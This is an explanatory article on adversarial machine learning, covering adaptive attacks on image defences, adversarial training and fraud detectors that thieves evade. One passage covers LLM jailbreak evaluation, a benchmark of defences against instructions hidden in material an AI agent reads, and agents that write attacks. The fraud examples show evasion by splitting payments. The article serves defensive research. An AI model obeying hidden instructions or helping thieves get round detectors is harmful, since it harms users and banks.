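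The advice to test defences with adaptive attacks spread quickly. Almost no defences came with such tests in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) took thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and got past all of them using existing techniques. Many defenders had reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of all thirteen, and all but one group replied and acknowledged that the attacks worked.

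| What the defence does | Accuracy under earlier attacks | Accuracy under an adaptive attack | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resizes and pads each image at random | 32.8% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Moves each image towards a more typical one before classifying it | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of the network | 50.0% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |

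The designers of the random resizing defence had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible", but Athalye and colleagues carried it out by averaging gradients over many random resizings. The third defence makes the network's output jump when the input changes even slightly. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out these jumps by averaging over 20,000 small changes to the input.

Simple arithmetic can sometimes show that a measurement is wrong. One of the thirteen defences was reported to have nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, since no pixel value between 0 and 1 is more than 0.5 from the middle. A classifier must give identical pictures the same label, so with ten equally common classes it could get at most 10% right.

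Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so their 100% success rate in breaking them does not estimate how often attacks would succeed against defences in general. They claim only that the original tests failed to support the underlying ideas, not that the ideas are worthless. Still, these defences had passed peer review with adaptive tests included, which is more evidence than a buyer of a commercial product usually sees.

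### Harder problems and automated attackers

The image problem is easy to state, but it remains largely unsolved after a decade. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call it a "toy" problem in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, and argue that the move to large language models has made matters worse. Someone attacking a chatbot has no perturbation budget, because any text might draw out a harmful answer. No formula defines "harmful", so researchers often ask another language model to judge, and an attack may fool the judge as well. A defence that uses the same judge as its own filter would automatically get a perfect score. Companies also update their models without notice, which makes results hard to repeat.

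Tests that use a fixed set of attacks remain common. *AutoDojo* (2026) evaluated ten defences against malicious instructions hidden in the material that an AI agent reads, and found that these fixed tests often overstated how well the defences worked.

Fraud against a bank has a clear measure of success, which is whether the money moves, but there is no agreed limit on what a thief may change.

Tramèr and colleagues maintained that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each defence needs its own. Some of the same researchers later tested whether AI agents could write these attacks. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark with 51 implementations of published image defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent receives the defence's code, 1,000 images and a budget, and must write an attack. A defence counts as broken if the attack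 reduces its accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on unaltered images.

In the first results, from March 2025, the best agent on published defences broke 11 of the 51. It got 31 of them running in a usable form and extracted gradients from 22, though some of those gradients were not useful. The agent thus failed more often because of untidy code and hidden gradients than at the final attack step. In the July version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that a combination of agents broke 37% of the published defences and 87% of the simplified ones. The strongest single model broke 30% of the published defences, compared with 13% for an older model that did almost as well on the simplified set.

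Breaking one of these implementations doesn't settle whether the defence works at its best, since Carlini and colleagues sometimes had to simplify them. The scores are also for models from mid-2025 and probably understate what agents can do now. In *Claudini* (2026), agents that designed and refined attacks on language models outperformed more than 30 existing methods. Tramèr and colleagues were right that no fixed recipe breaks every defence, but an agent doesn't need one if it can read the code and revise its attack. Defenders could benefit by running such an agent on a defence before releasing it.

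### Does the worst case matter?

Much of the evidence about real attackers suggests that worst-case scores overstate practical danger. The phishers that Apruzzese and colleagues studied, for example, made do with cropping and blurring. A robust accuracy of 0% means that a harmful change exists for every input, but it doesn't measure how likely anyone is to find one or how much a bank would lose.

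However, a score based on today's attackers holds only while they keep using the same methods, and a detector that stops those methods gives them a reason to change. Athalye and colleagues therefore require a defence to withstand future attacks within its threat model as well as existing ones. Rando and colleagues add that withstanding small changes is "necessary" for robustness but "not sufficient". An attacker who may make large changes may also make small ones, so a classifier that fails the narrow test fails the wider one too. But a classifier that passes the narrow test may still fail the wider one, so the usual scores can understate the danger. For instance, a test that altered only one payment would have missed the three-way split.

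This reply works only if real attackers could make the changes that the threat model permits. A detector may be adequate even if it fails on inputs that no payment could produce. The objection therefore justifies choosing a realistic threat model, with valid payments and a limited number of tries, but it doesn't justify giving up the search for the worst case within that model.

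## Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a classifier on examples altered, within set limits, to maximise its error, and recomputing those alterations as the classifier changes. It held up when Athalye and colleagues broke most of the other defences they tested, and almost all of the most robust image classifiers since then have used it.

The robust risk in the previous section measures a finished classifier. Mądry and colleagues made the same quantity the goal of training:

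min over θ of E[max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

The inner part is still the attacker's problem. In the outer part, the defender chooses the parameters θ to minimize the average of the worst losses. If no change is permitted, this is ordinary training.

### The training loop

For a neural network, the loop has five steps:

1. Take a small batch of training examples with their true labels.
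2. Attack the current network on each example with projected gradient descent. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.
3. Replace each example with its altered version, but keep the true label.
4. Adjust θ slightly to reduce the loss on the altered examples.
5. Take the next batch and attack the adjusted network.

Step 4 holds the altered examples fixed, although the worst change to each one depends on θ. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for a real network, but Mądry and colleagues found that the worst-case loss fell steadily anyway.

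Suppose a bank trains the invented payment detector this way and assumes that thieves will cut an amount by up to 3,500 euros. The 8,000-euro theft, which scores 1.2, then enters training as a 4,500-euro payment that scores −0.2 and isn't flagged. Training can correct this miss by raising the constant, which flags more payments of every kind. It can also move weight from the amount to features that thieves can't change as easily.

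A simpler method is to attack the classifier once, add the resulting examples to the training data and fit the classifier again. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) calls this adversarial retraining. The added examples exploit the old classifier's weak spots, whereas the loop searches for new ones after every adjustment.

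Generating fresh attacks during training is not enough if the attacks are weak. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network on the one-step attack with large perturbation budgets, it overfitted to the narrow set of inputs that this attack produces. It did poorly on unaltered images and had no resistance to projected gradient descent.

### From 44% to 74%

In the first experiments on handwritten digits, the one-step attack with a budget of 0.3 cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. The hardened network classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly, and 89.3% under the strongest attack, which took 100 steps from each of 20 starting points.

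The results on CIFAR-10 were weaker. Adversarial training lowered the network's accuracy on unaltered images by about eight percentage points, and the network classified fewer than half of the attacked images correctly. Network size mattered a great deal. The smallest networks could learn the ordinary task, but when trained against projected gradient descent they gave every image the same label. A robust classifier needs a more complicated boundary because it has to keep the whole region around each example on the correct side.

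RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests such models with AutoAttack and lowers a score when somebody finds a stronger attack. As of April 2026, its CIFAR-10 leader was a network from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. These entries show the progress for changes of up to 8/255:

| Model | Year | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
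|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | – | 94.78% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Network trained with extra unlabelled images | 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Larger network with extra images | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Network trained with 50 million synthetic images | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, with 300 million synthetic images | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

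An add-on called MeanSparse briefly appeared to raise the leader's score to 75.28%, but a stronger attack reduced it to 73.10%, below the score without the add-on.

The best ImageNet result also uses MeanSparse. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports its accuracy as 78.80% on unaltered images and 62.12% under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255. The 62.12% may be too high, since RobustBench also had to lower MeanSparse's score on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, from 44.78% to 42.25%.

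Bunzel found no model newer than 2024 on the leaderboard. Many researchers have moved on to language models, so the standstill doesn't prove that the method has reached its limit.

### Computing cost and a possible ceiling

Each attack step in adversarial training requires a separate pass through the network. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with the usual ten attack steps takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang (2024) also attributes the difficulty of scaling up the method to the attacks made during training.

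To find out how much scale could achieve, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on synthetic datasets of varying size and quality. For perfect synthetic data, their formula is

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains. The formula implies that N and D should grow at about the same rate. A network of 79 million parameters, chosen with this method, beat an earlier record holder of 267 million by about one percentage point for the same training cost.

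Much larger training runs are unlikely to be a practical way to match human performance. The leading network took over 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching humans would take about 10³⁰, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. They also predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, regardless of computing power.

Some of the remaining error comes from the test itself. Three members of the team and GPT-4 examined the 2,629 altered images that the leading network got wrong. The team classed 727 as invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or made it look like something else. Leaving those out raises the network's score from 73.7% to 79.5%. The study was small, and its human judges were not independent. The cost estimate also extrapolates across nine orders of magnitude from one family of networks,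 so it is good evidence that current methods scale badly but weaker evidence about untried methods.

Larger models are not always more robust to adversarial attacks. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites work in which larger models were generally more robust on ImageNet, but also work in which larger language models were not consistently more robust.

### Why robustness needs more data

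A 2018 proof by Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues concerns two classes that differ slightly in each of many noisy features. In an invented example with 10,000 features, each feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with noise of standard deviation 5, and the learner doesn't know in advance which class has the +1.

Suppose the learner sees one labelled example and uses the example's values as the weights of a linear classifier. On a new input, the 10,000 small signals add up to about 10,000, while the noise in the score has a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier is almost never wrong.

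An attacker who can change every feature by 0.5 can exploit the weights even though they are mostly noise. Their average size is about 4.1, so the attacker can shift the score by 10,000 × 0.5 × 4.1, or roughly 20,000, which is twice the signal. If the learner averages ten examples instead of using one, much of the noise cancels and the average size of the weights falls to 1.5. The attacker can then shift the score by only 7,500, and the classifier withstands more than 99% of attacks.

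Schmidt and colleagues proved that every learning method, not just averaging, faces a similar requirement. If the data have d features and the noise is near the highest level at which one example is enough for ordinary accuracy, robust learning needs a number of examples at least proportional to ε²√d / log d.

The leaderboard is consistent with this result. Two CIFAR-10 entries from the same 2020 paper use the same network design, and extra images raised robust accuracy from 57.1% to 65.9%. The extra images need not be real. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.7% with only synthetic ones.

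### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues (2019) constructed data for which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. In a numerical example, one strong feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. Each of 900 weak features averages only 0.1 in the direction of the correct class, with noise of standard deviation 1. A classifier that adds up the weak features is 99.9% accurate, but an attacker who can change every feature by 0.2 can make all 900 averages point to the wrong class.

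Any classifier with 99% accuracy has this problem. The strong feature is wrong on 5% of inputs, but the classifier can be wrong on at most 1%, so it must follow the weak features in at least four-fifths of the cases where the strong feature is wrong. The attack makes the other 95% of inputs look just like these cases, so the classifier follows the weak features at the same rate, this time wrongly. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

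Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues objected in 2020 that real images are not like this. In CIFAR-10, any two images from different classes differ by more than 0.2 in at least one pixel value, while attacks are usually limited to changing each value by about 0.03. A classifier could therefore be right on every image and every permitted alteration of it. They blamed the loss of accuracy on training methods. They showed that such a classifier exists, but not that anyone can learn it from the available images.

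Nobody has yet closed the accuracy gap between robust and ordinary models. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same architecture and found that, for changes limited per pixel, the robust ones were less accurate by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 leader is only about one point below RobustBench's ordinary network, but that comparison understates the gap because the leader is larger and was trained on far more images. The best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5%.

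Combining models reduces the loss of accuracy on unaltered inputs. MixedNUTS, which mixes the outputs of an ordinary network and a hardened one, scores 95.19% on unaltered images and 69.71% under attack. Even a small loss can be expensive for a bank. A bank that handles a million legitimate payments a day would stop another 10,000 of them if it flagged one percentage point more.

### Training for too long

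Leslie Rice and colleagues (2020) found that adversarially trained networks' robust accuracy on test images peaked soon after the first cut in the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to θ. It then fell for the rest of training, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. Ordinary networks, by contrast, often keep improving on test images long after they have learned their training images almost perfectly.

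The remedy is to stop training when robust accuracy on held-out images peaks. Rice and colleagues reported that this alone matched nearly all the improvements to adversarial training published by then. RobustBench lists their model at 53.42% robust accuracy, against 53.08% for TRADES, a well-known method that balances the loss on unaltered and altered images. However, Rice and colleagues used a wider network, so the scores do not isolate the effect of the training method.

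### Changes outside the budget

Adversarial training prepares a network only for the kinds of changes allowed during training. Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier lost accuracy sharply when the limit on the attacker's changes rose slightly above the 0.3 used in training.

Training a model to resist more kinds of change can create conflicts. Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh (2019) proved this with data much like that of Tsipras and colleagues. Suppose one attacker may change every feature by 0.2, while another may change features by any amounts that add up to 2. The first attacker reverses the 900 weak features, while the second uses the full 2 on the strong feature and turns −1 into +1.

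Both attacks produce an input whose strong feature points to one class and whose weak features point to the other. The input's true class depends on which attack produced it, so whichever class the classifier chooses, one of the attacks succeeds. A classifier that resists one attack is therefore vulnerable to the other.

Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on MNIST against attacks under three kinds of distance limit at once, and got a robust accuracy of only about 50%. They attributed this to gradient masking, in which training makes a network's gradients less useful to the attacks used in training.

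Rotating or shifting an image changes many pixels by a large amount, so the usual perturbation budgets don't cover it. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* cites evidence that leading models were vulnerable to both. Network design can help a little. Singh, Croce and Hein found that processing an image with a few convolutional layers, instead of cutting it straight into patches, improved resistance to kinds of change not used in training.

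### Decision trees

A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the amount is over 5,000 euros, and each path through the tests ends in a score. Trees are often used on tables of payments, but the training loop doesn't work on them. A small change in the amount usually crosses no threshold, so the score stays the same and the gradient is zero. Training also can't adjust a tree's parameters slightly after each attack, because the usual algorithms choose one test at a time and don't revise earlier ones.

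For a single tree, an attacker can find the smallest successful change without gradients. Each path accepts a range of values for each feature, so the attacker measures the payment's distance to every path that ends in "legitimate" and picks the nearest. Detectors often add up the scores of hundreds of trees, so the altered payment must fit a combination of paths, one in each tree. Alex Kantchelian and colleagues showed in 2016 that finding the smallest change is then NP-hard, though they could do it for moderately large ensembles with integer programming. They also hardened an ensemble by attacking it as it grew and adding the evasive examples to the training data before fitting the next tree. This is probably the nearest equivalent of Mądry and colleagues' loop.

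Hongge Chen and colleagues (2019) instead changed how the training algorithm chooses the tests in a decision tree. Suppose a bank has ten training payments, five of them fraudulent. Testing whether the amount is over 5,000 euros classifies all ten correctly, but four of the frauds are between 5,000 and 6,000 euros. Testing whether the payee's account is less than a month old classifies nine correctly. An ordinary algorithm chooses the amount test. If thieves can cut the amount by 1,000 euros but can't get hold of older accounts, the amount test classifies only six correctly in the worst case, while the account test still classifies nine correctly. A robust algorithm therefore chooses the account test, even though that test misclassifies one unaltered payment.

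### Do impossible attacks make useful training data?

Adversarial training needs many attacks, and realistic ones are slow to make. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that altering a working malware file took 45.3 seconds on average, while altering its features without ensuring that a real file could have them took 0.002 seconds. At those speeds, making 10,000 examples would take more than five days with the realistic method and about 20 seconds with the unrealistic one. They tested whether training a classifier on the fast, unrealistic attacks could prepare it for the realistic ones.

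For text, the unrealistic attack misspelled words, turning "poorly" into "pKorly", for example. The realistic attack, TextFooler, replaced words with synonyms. After hardening, the classifiers had these robust accuracies against TextFooler:

| Task | No hardening | Trained on misspellings | Trained on synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
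| News topics | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |

Training on misspellings helped, but much less than training on synonyms, and it was still less effective with four times as many misspellings. Training on TextFooler's synonyms also protected against a different synonym attack.

The result was the opposite for detectors of botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. Projected gradient descent produced only impossible traffic records, but training on them raised accuracy against FENCE, an attack that keeps records consistent, from 0%, 71% and 85% on the three datasets to 100% on all of them. The perfect scores deserve some suspicion because FENCE relies on gradients, which the training may have obscured. For malware, training on unrealistic examples gave little or no protection.

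Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the difference to where the attacks move an input. In the botnet data, both attacks pushed records in nearly the same direction. In the malware data, the directions differed and the unrealistic changes were much smaller. The text attacks also had similar directions, but the misspelled sentences covered a smaller region than the ones with synonyms, so similar directions alone do not explain the difference.

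Training the payment detector on small cuts to the amount might therefore stop a thief who slightly reduces a payment. It would do little against a thief who first sends the payee one euro, because that changes the other two features and not the amount. To check for this kind of mismatch, a bank needs to make only a few hundred realistic evasions with the slow method and see whether the fast method changes the same features.

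## Why retraining alone does not restore robustness

Adversarial training exposes a classifier to attacks while it learns. A bank that retrains its fraud detector usually does something simpler. "Retraining" covers three practices that protect against different things.

Refitting on recent data means running the same training procedure on newer labelled payments. If customers start paying through a new app, a detector fitted to last month's payments will learn that this is normal. Adding caught attacks means putting confirmed frauds into the training set, often with extra weight because frauds are rare. Generating likely attacks in advance means working out how thieves could get past the current detector, creating payments that would do so, and training on them as labelled frauds. Adversarial training is the most thorough version of this.

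Retraining can keep up with almost any change in the data that doesn't depend on the classifier, such as the December rise in spending. Dalvi and colleagues made this point about methods for handling concept drift (patterns that shift over time). Fraud does depend on the classifier, because thieves choose amounts to stay within the detector's limits and choose new ones when retraining changes those limits.

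### The argument

The argument below concerns refitting and adding caught attacks, which is what most people mean by retraining.

1. Retraining learns only from the labelled examples it receives.
2. The attacker chooses the next attack after the new model is in place.
3. The new model still misclassifies some valid inputs that would make the attacker money.
4. The attacker can find one of these inputs for less than it earns.

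So profitable evasion remains possible.

The conclusion follows from the last two premises alone. The first two explain why the third is likely to be true again after every round of retraining. Training on old examples doesn't guarantee that a model will correctly classify payments nobody has sent yet, and the attacker can search for ones it gets wrong once it is running. Retraining may still be useful, since it may reduce losses considerably even if evasion stays profitable.

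### Changing one constant

The invented payment detector shows both effects. It currently counts a payee as new for a full day, and a thief can get 18,500 euros past it in payments of 7,400, 6,200 and 4,900. Suppose the victim complains and the bank adds these three payments to its training set as frauds. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that retraining changes only the constant, from −5 to −4, which raises every score by 1. The three payments now score 0.96, 0.98 and 0.96, so the new detector flags all of them.

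A bank that tested the new detector on its own records would conclude that the detector had stopped an 18,500-euro theft, but the next thief will send different amounts.

| Amount (euros) | n | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 4,900 | 0 | 1.96 + 0 + 2 − 4 = −0.04 |
| 3,700 | 1 | 1.48 + 0.5 + 2 − 4 = −0.02 |
| 2,400 | 2 | 0.96 + 1 + 2 − 4 = −0.04 |

These payments total 11,000 euros, so the change saves the bank 7,500 euros, not 18,500. It also affects honest customers, because the limit for the day's first payment to a new payee has dropped from 7,500 euros to 5,000. The detector now flags anyone who pays a new builder or used-car seller an amount in between.

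A patient thief can steal more than the original theft by first sending the payee one euro and waiting a full day, until the payee no longer counts as new. The thief then sends 9,900, 8,700 and 7,400 euros, a total of 26,000, although the delay gives the victim a chance to notice. The three payments the bank caught all went to a new payee, so they contained no example of this method.

### Anticipation

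A bank can generate its own training examples of frauds altered to evade detection. *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (2016) describes how to harden any learning method against any attack that a program can simulate. The defender fits a classifier, works out how each known fraud could be altered to evade it, adds the altered frauds to the training set and fits again, until there is nothing new to add. The training set then contains the altered frauds that best evade the final classifier, along with those generated against earlier ones. The total loss on this set is therefore an upper bound on the loss from the frauds altered to evade the final classifier, and training lowers this bound.

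This is a good answer to the first premise, which is why the argument is about retraining *alone*. However, the bound holds only for the attack the defender simulated, and adversarial training has the same limit.

Simulated attacks on payments also have to start with the raw payment data. A thief changes a payment, but a bank's classifier often uses features computed from many payments, such as an average over the past week. Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, alter the raw data and recompute the features inside the training loop. On real card data, this prevented a performance drop of about 30% under attack and reduced performance by less than 7% when there was no attack. Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, published the work, so an independent test would be useful.

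### Features that thieves can't change

If a thief can't change any of the features a detector uses, the detector gives every version of the theft the same score, so if it flags one version, it flags them all. The third premise would then be false.

The features that a thief can least control mostly describe the victim. For example, the age of the victim's bank account is the same whether the victim or a thief sends the money. A detector that relied on such features and ignored the amount, time and payee could hardly distinguish a theft from a rent payment.

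Features that a thief can fake only at some expense are more useful. In *Robust Fraud Transaction Detection*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the example of the number of days since an account passed certification, because a thief who wants an old account has to maintain one for a long time. They argue that a fixed model could be safe from a clever enough fraudster only if it had no adversarial examples, which they consider unrealistic. Their system picks features at random, with probabilities calculated from what each feature costs to fake and how much a thief would gain, so thieves risk paying to fake a feature that the detector ignores.

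They tested it on transactions from a large online payment company that had suffered a wave of attacks in January 2023. Compared with traditional ways of making detectors robust, it improved the F1 score by an average of 67.5% over two months. The F1 score combines the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent with the share of frauds that the detector flags. The data is unusually realistic because actual criminals had faked the features, but they did so to get past the company's detector at the time, not the new one.

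### Fast updates

Under the second premise, the attacker can adapt after the bank deploys its detector. The bank could try to prevent this by changing the detector before attackers have time to learn how it works.

Mead, Lewris and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Fraud in Adversarial Environments*, tested this with a simulated fraudster who learned by trial and error. The fraudster used 200 stolen cards in turn, making at most five purchases on each and abandoning a card once a purchase was refused. A small purchase earned 5 dollars if it went through, and a large one earned 50. The first purchase on each card cost the fraudster 50 dollars, to represent the price of stealing the card. Mead and colleagues had trained the detector on a bank's real card data. It was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum like the payment score into a probability.

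When the detector never changed, the fraudster soon found the best sequence of purchases and stuck to it. The fraudster captured a smaller share of the available money when Mead and colleagues moved the detector's threshold at random every 64 cards. The share fell again when they moved it every 32 cards, and again at every 16, but moving it more often than that made no further difference.

The bank in this experiment learned nothing between updates and gained only from being unpredictable, so the result supports changing a detector often, even when the changes don't come from new data. The experiment probably overstates the benefit, though, because the simulated fraudster averaged the results of all its past purchases, including those made under thresholds no longer in use. A real fraudster could give recent results more weight, or choose a sequence of purchases that does fairly well at every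 threshold in the range. The detector was also weak, with an AUC (a measure of ranking quality on which guessing scores 0.5) of 0.64.

How quickly a gang adapts to a fraud detector depends on how many stolen cards it can try, rather than on how many days pass. A gang that can try sixteen cards in an afternoon will adapt faster than a bank that updates its detector every week, and banks often have to wait for labels before they can retrain at all.

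### Making evasion expensive

The fourth premise is about money. In Dalvi and colleagues' model, a spammer alters a message only if the changes cost less than delivery is worth. They set the value of a delivered message at 20 and the cost of each added word at 1, so their spammer would add at most 20 words.

A thief also has to pay for finding out what works. Let G be the take from one theft, c the cost of setting it up, s the cost of finding the detector's limits and k the number of thefts the thief can carry out before the detector changes. Then

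profit = k(G − c) − s

Suppose each theft costs 3,000 euros to set up, and finding the detector's limits costs 6,000 euros in time and test accounts. With the new constant, the thief takes 11,000 euros and clears 8,000 on each theft, so a single theft pays for the search. If the bank makes it harder to open accounts and the cost of the search rises to 30,000 euros, the thief needs four thefts to make a profit. If the bank also changes its detector after every three thefts, the thief clears only 24,000 euros from each search and loses money.

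Frequent updates and expensive testing therefore reinforce each other, and neither would have been enough here on its own. But a gang that sells what it learns to other gangs spreads the search cost over more thefts, so the bank can't judge k from one gang's activity. For a detector that adds up weighted features, Lowd and Meek's procedure needs only a small number of test payments, so most of the search cost s has to come from the price of each test.

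Some evidence suggests that fraudsters respond to prices. Tan and colleagues report from the payment company's own statistics that more than 60% of fraudsters stopped buying new accounts to fake features when those accounts became more expensive.

The conclusion of the four-premise argument fails if evasion costs more than it brings in, if the thief has to commit first, or if the detector leaves no profitable variant to find. A thief commits first, for instance, by spending months preparing accounts that the bank learns to recognise before they are used. A bank could come close to leaving no profitable variant by blocking all transfers to new payees above 500 euros a day, but this would anger a great many customers. Outside these cases, retraining reduces how much thieves steal but does not stop them.

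### The contest as a game

If the attacker will respond to the model, the defender can try to work out the response before choosing the model. Dalvi and colleagues built a spam filter that does this. An ordinary filter asks how likely a spammer is to write the message x′ as it stands. Theirs asks how likely a spammer is to end up sending x′ after disguising some other message:

P(x′ sent | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over every x that the spammer would turn into x′

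The sum includes x′ itself if the spammer would send it without changes.

The new filter missed 93 of the 481 spam messages when words were added to them, while the ordinary filter missed all 481. When synonyms were used instead, the new filter missed 164 and the ordinary one missed 408. False positives also fell from two to none in the test with added words. The new filter is designed on the assumption that spammers always disguise obvious advertisements, so it treats an undisguised message that looks like spam as probably legitimate.

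That assumption is also a weakness, because the excellent scores depend on the spammer making exactly the move the defender predicted. If a spammer could have disguised an advertisement but sends it unaltered, the formula assigns such spam a probability of zero, and the filter lets it through.

Dalvi and colleagues then had the spammer and the filter take turns adapting for many rounds. The spammer padded messages with the words that the filter treated as the strongest signs of legitimate mail. Those words became common in spam, so the refitted filter stopped treating them as signs of legitimate mail, and the spammer dropped them. The next filter, fitted to spam without those words, treated them as signs of legitimate mail again. The filter's results kept alternating between two values, although the filter designed to anticipate the spammer's changes did better than the ordinary one throughout.

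### Choosing first

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, let the defender move first and assume that the attacker sees the result. Economists call this a Stackelberg game. If r(w) is the attacker's best response to a model with parameters w, the defender looks for the w that minimises

defender's cost(w, r(w))

In the payment example, suppose the bank can set the constant to −5, −4 or −3, and a thief makes up to three payments. For every such theft, there are 200 honest first payments of 5,000 to 7,500 euros to new payees, and 1,000 of 2,500 to 5,000 euros. Each of these honest payments that the detector flags costs the bank 20 euros. These figures are invented.

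| Constant | Thief's best take | Cost of flagged honest payments | Total cost to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 18,500 | 0 | 18,500 |
| −4 | 11,000 | 4,000 | 15,000 |
| −3 | 3,600 | 24,000 | 27,600 |

A bank that works out the thief's response in advance chooses −4 and keeps it.

A bank that refits on the latest records can keep switching between two settings. Suppose it starts at −5 and a thief makes payments of 7,400, 6,200 and 4,900 euros. On those records, −4 would have stopped all three and cost 4,000 euros in flagged honest payments, so the bank switches to −4. The thief then makes payments of 4,900, 3,700 and 2,400 euros, which get through at either setting. On the new records, −4 costs 15,000 euros and −5 costs 11,000, because −5 flags no honest payments. The bank therefore returns to −5, and the thief resumes the larger payments, which total 18,500 euros. Over the cycle the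 bank loses an average of 16,750 euros a round, compared with 15,000 if it had stayed at −4.

Keeping the old records delays this but doesn't prevent it. With one round of large payments and three rounds of small ones in the training set, a constant of −4 still looks cheaper than −5, but a fourth round of small payments reverses the order. The records can't show that the large payments stopped only because of the constant.

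Brückner and Scheffer point out that it is often too pessimistic to assume an attacker wants the defender to do as badly as possible, since a fraudster's goal is to make money. They also compared their approach with an earlier one in which both sides move at once. That is reasonable if the attacker knows nothing about the model, but an attacker who can probe the model learns something about it. They note that card fraudsters adjust how much they charge per transaction and per day, and at which kinds of business, to avoid triggering alerts.

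The experiments used four collections of email, training each filter on 400 messages from the oldest part of a collection and testing it on later mail from 20 consecutive periods. The best version of the sequential-move model did significantly better than ordinary logistic regression in 57 of the 80 comparisons and significantly worse in five. Against the model with simultaneous moves, it won 16 and lost 14, so nearly all of the gain came from modelling an opponent rather than from the order of the moves. Modelling the opponent gave no clear advantage in a collection that covered only about three months, where the mail had barely changed. The gap between the methods also narrowed as the training sets grew.

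The spammers who wrote those emails had never encountered these filters. The test shows that modelling an opponent helps predict how spam will change over the years, but it doesn't show how well the filters would have worked once spammers adapted to them.

### People who aren't criminals

*Strategic Classification* (2015) studies the same order of moves in a wider setting, where the people being judged, such as loan applicants or students, change what they can to get a better decision. Each person weighs the benefit of a favourable decision against the cost of the change. If the defender knows these costs, one remedy is to shift the boundary. Suppose the bank wants to stop thefts of 7,500 euros or more, and a thief will give up at most 2,000 euros to get a payment through. The bank sets its limit at 5,500. A thief with 8,000 euros to move would have to give up over 2,500, so he doesn't try.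 The limit also blocks an honest customer who needs to pay 6,000 euros.

In practice the bank wouldn't know the 2,000. In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017), the defender learns from how people respond to a series of classifiers. The paper compares the defender's average loss with that of the best single classifier in hindsight, accounting for how people would have responded differently to that classifier. The bank's test on stored records, which showed the new constant saving 18,500 euros, did not account for such changes in behaviour.

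Most of this work assumes that people adapt at once. *A Gentle Introduction to Gradient-Based Optimization and Variational Inequalities for Machine Learning* (2023) describes a more realistic version in which they take time. The contest can then end in either of two equilibria, depending on whether the defender acts proactively or reactively. How often a bank updates its detector can therefore affect both the outcome and how quickly the contest reaches it.

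### When repeated retraining settles

The bank's cycle doesn't require a criminal. A traffic app that sends drivers down a quiet road soon makes the road busy, and its next forecast has to deal with the result. *Performative Prediction* (2020) gives a general theory of predictions that change what they predict. Let D(θ) be the distribution of the data that appear when the model θ is in use. Repeated retraining then means

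θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θₜ)

A model is stable if retraining it on the data produced by its deployment gives the same model. A model is optimal if no other model would have a lower loss when each is measured on the data its own deployment would produce.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, sets out when retraining reaches a stable model. Three numbers matter. The first, ε, is the furthest the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. The others describe the loss: γ is how sharply it curves upwards around its minimum, and β limits how fast its slope can change when the model or the data change. If

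ε < γ/β

then retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ. If the loss lacks the required shape, or the data respond too strongly, there is no guarantee.

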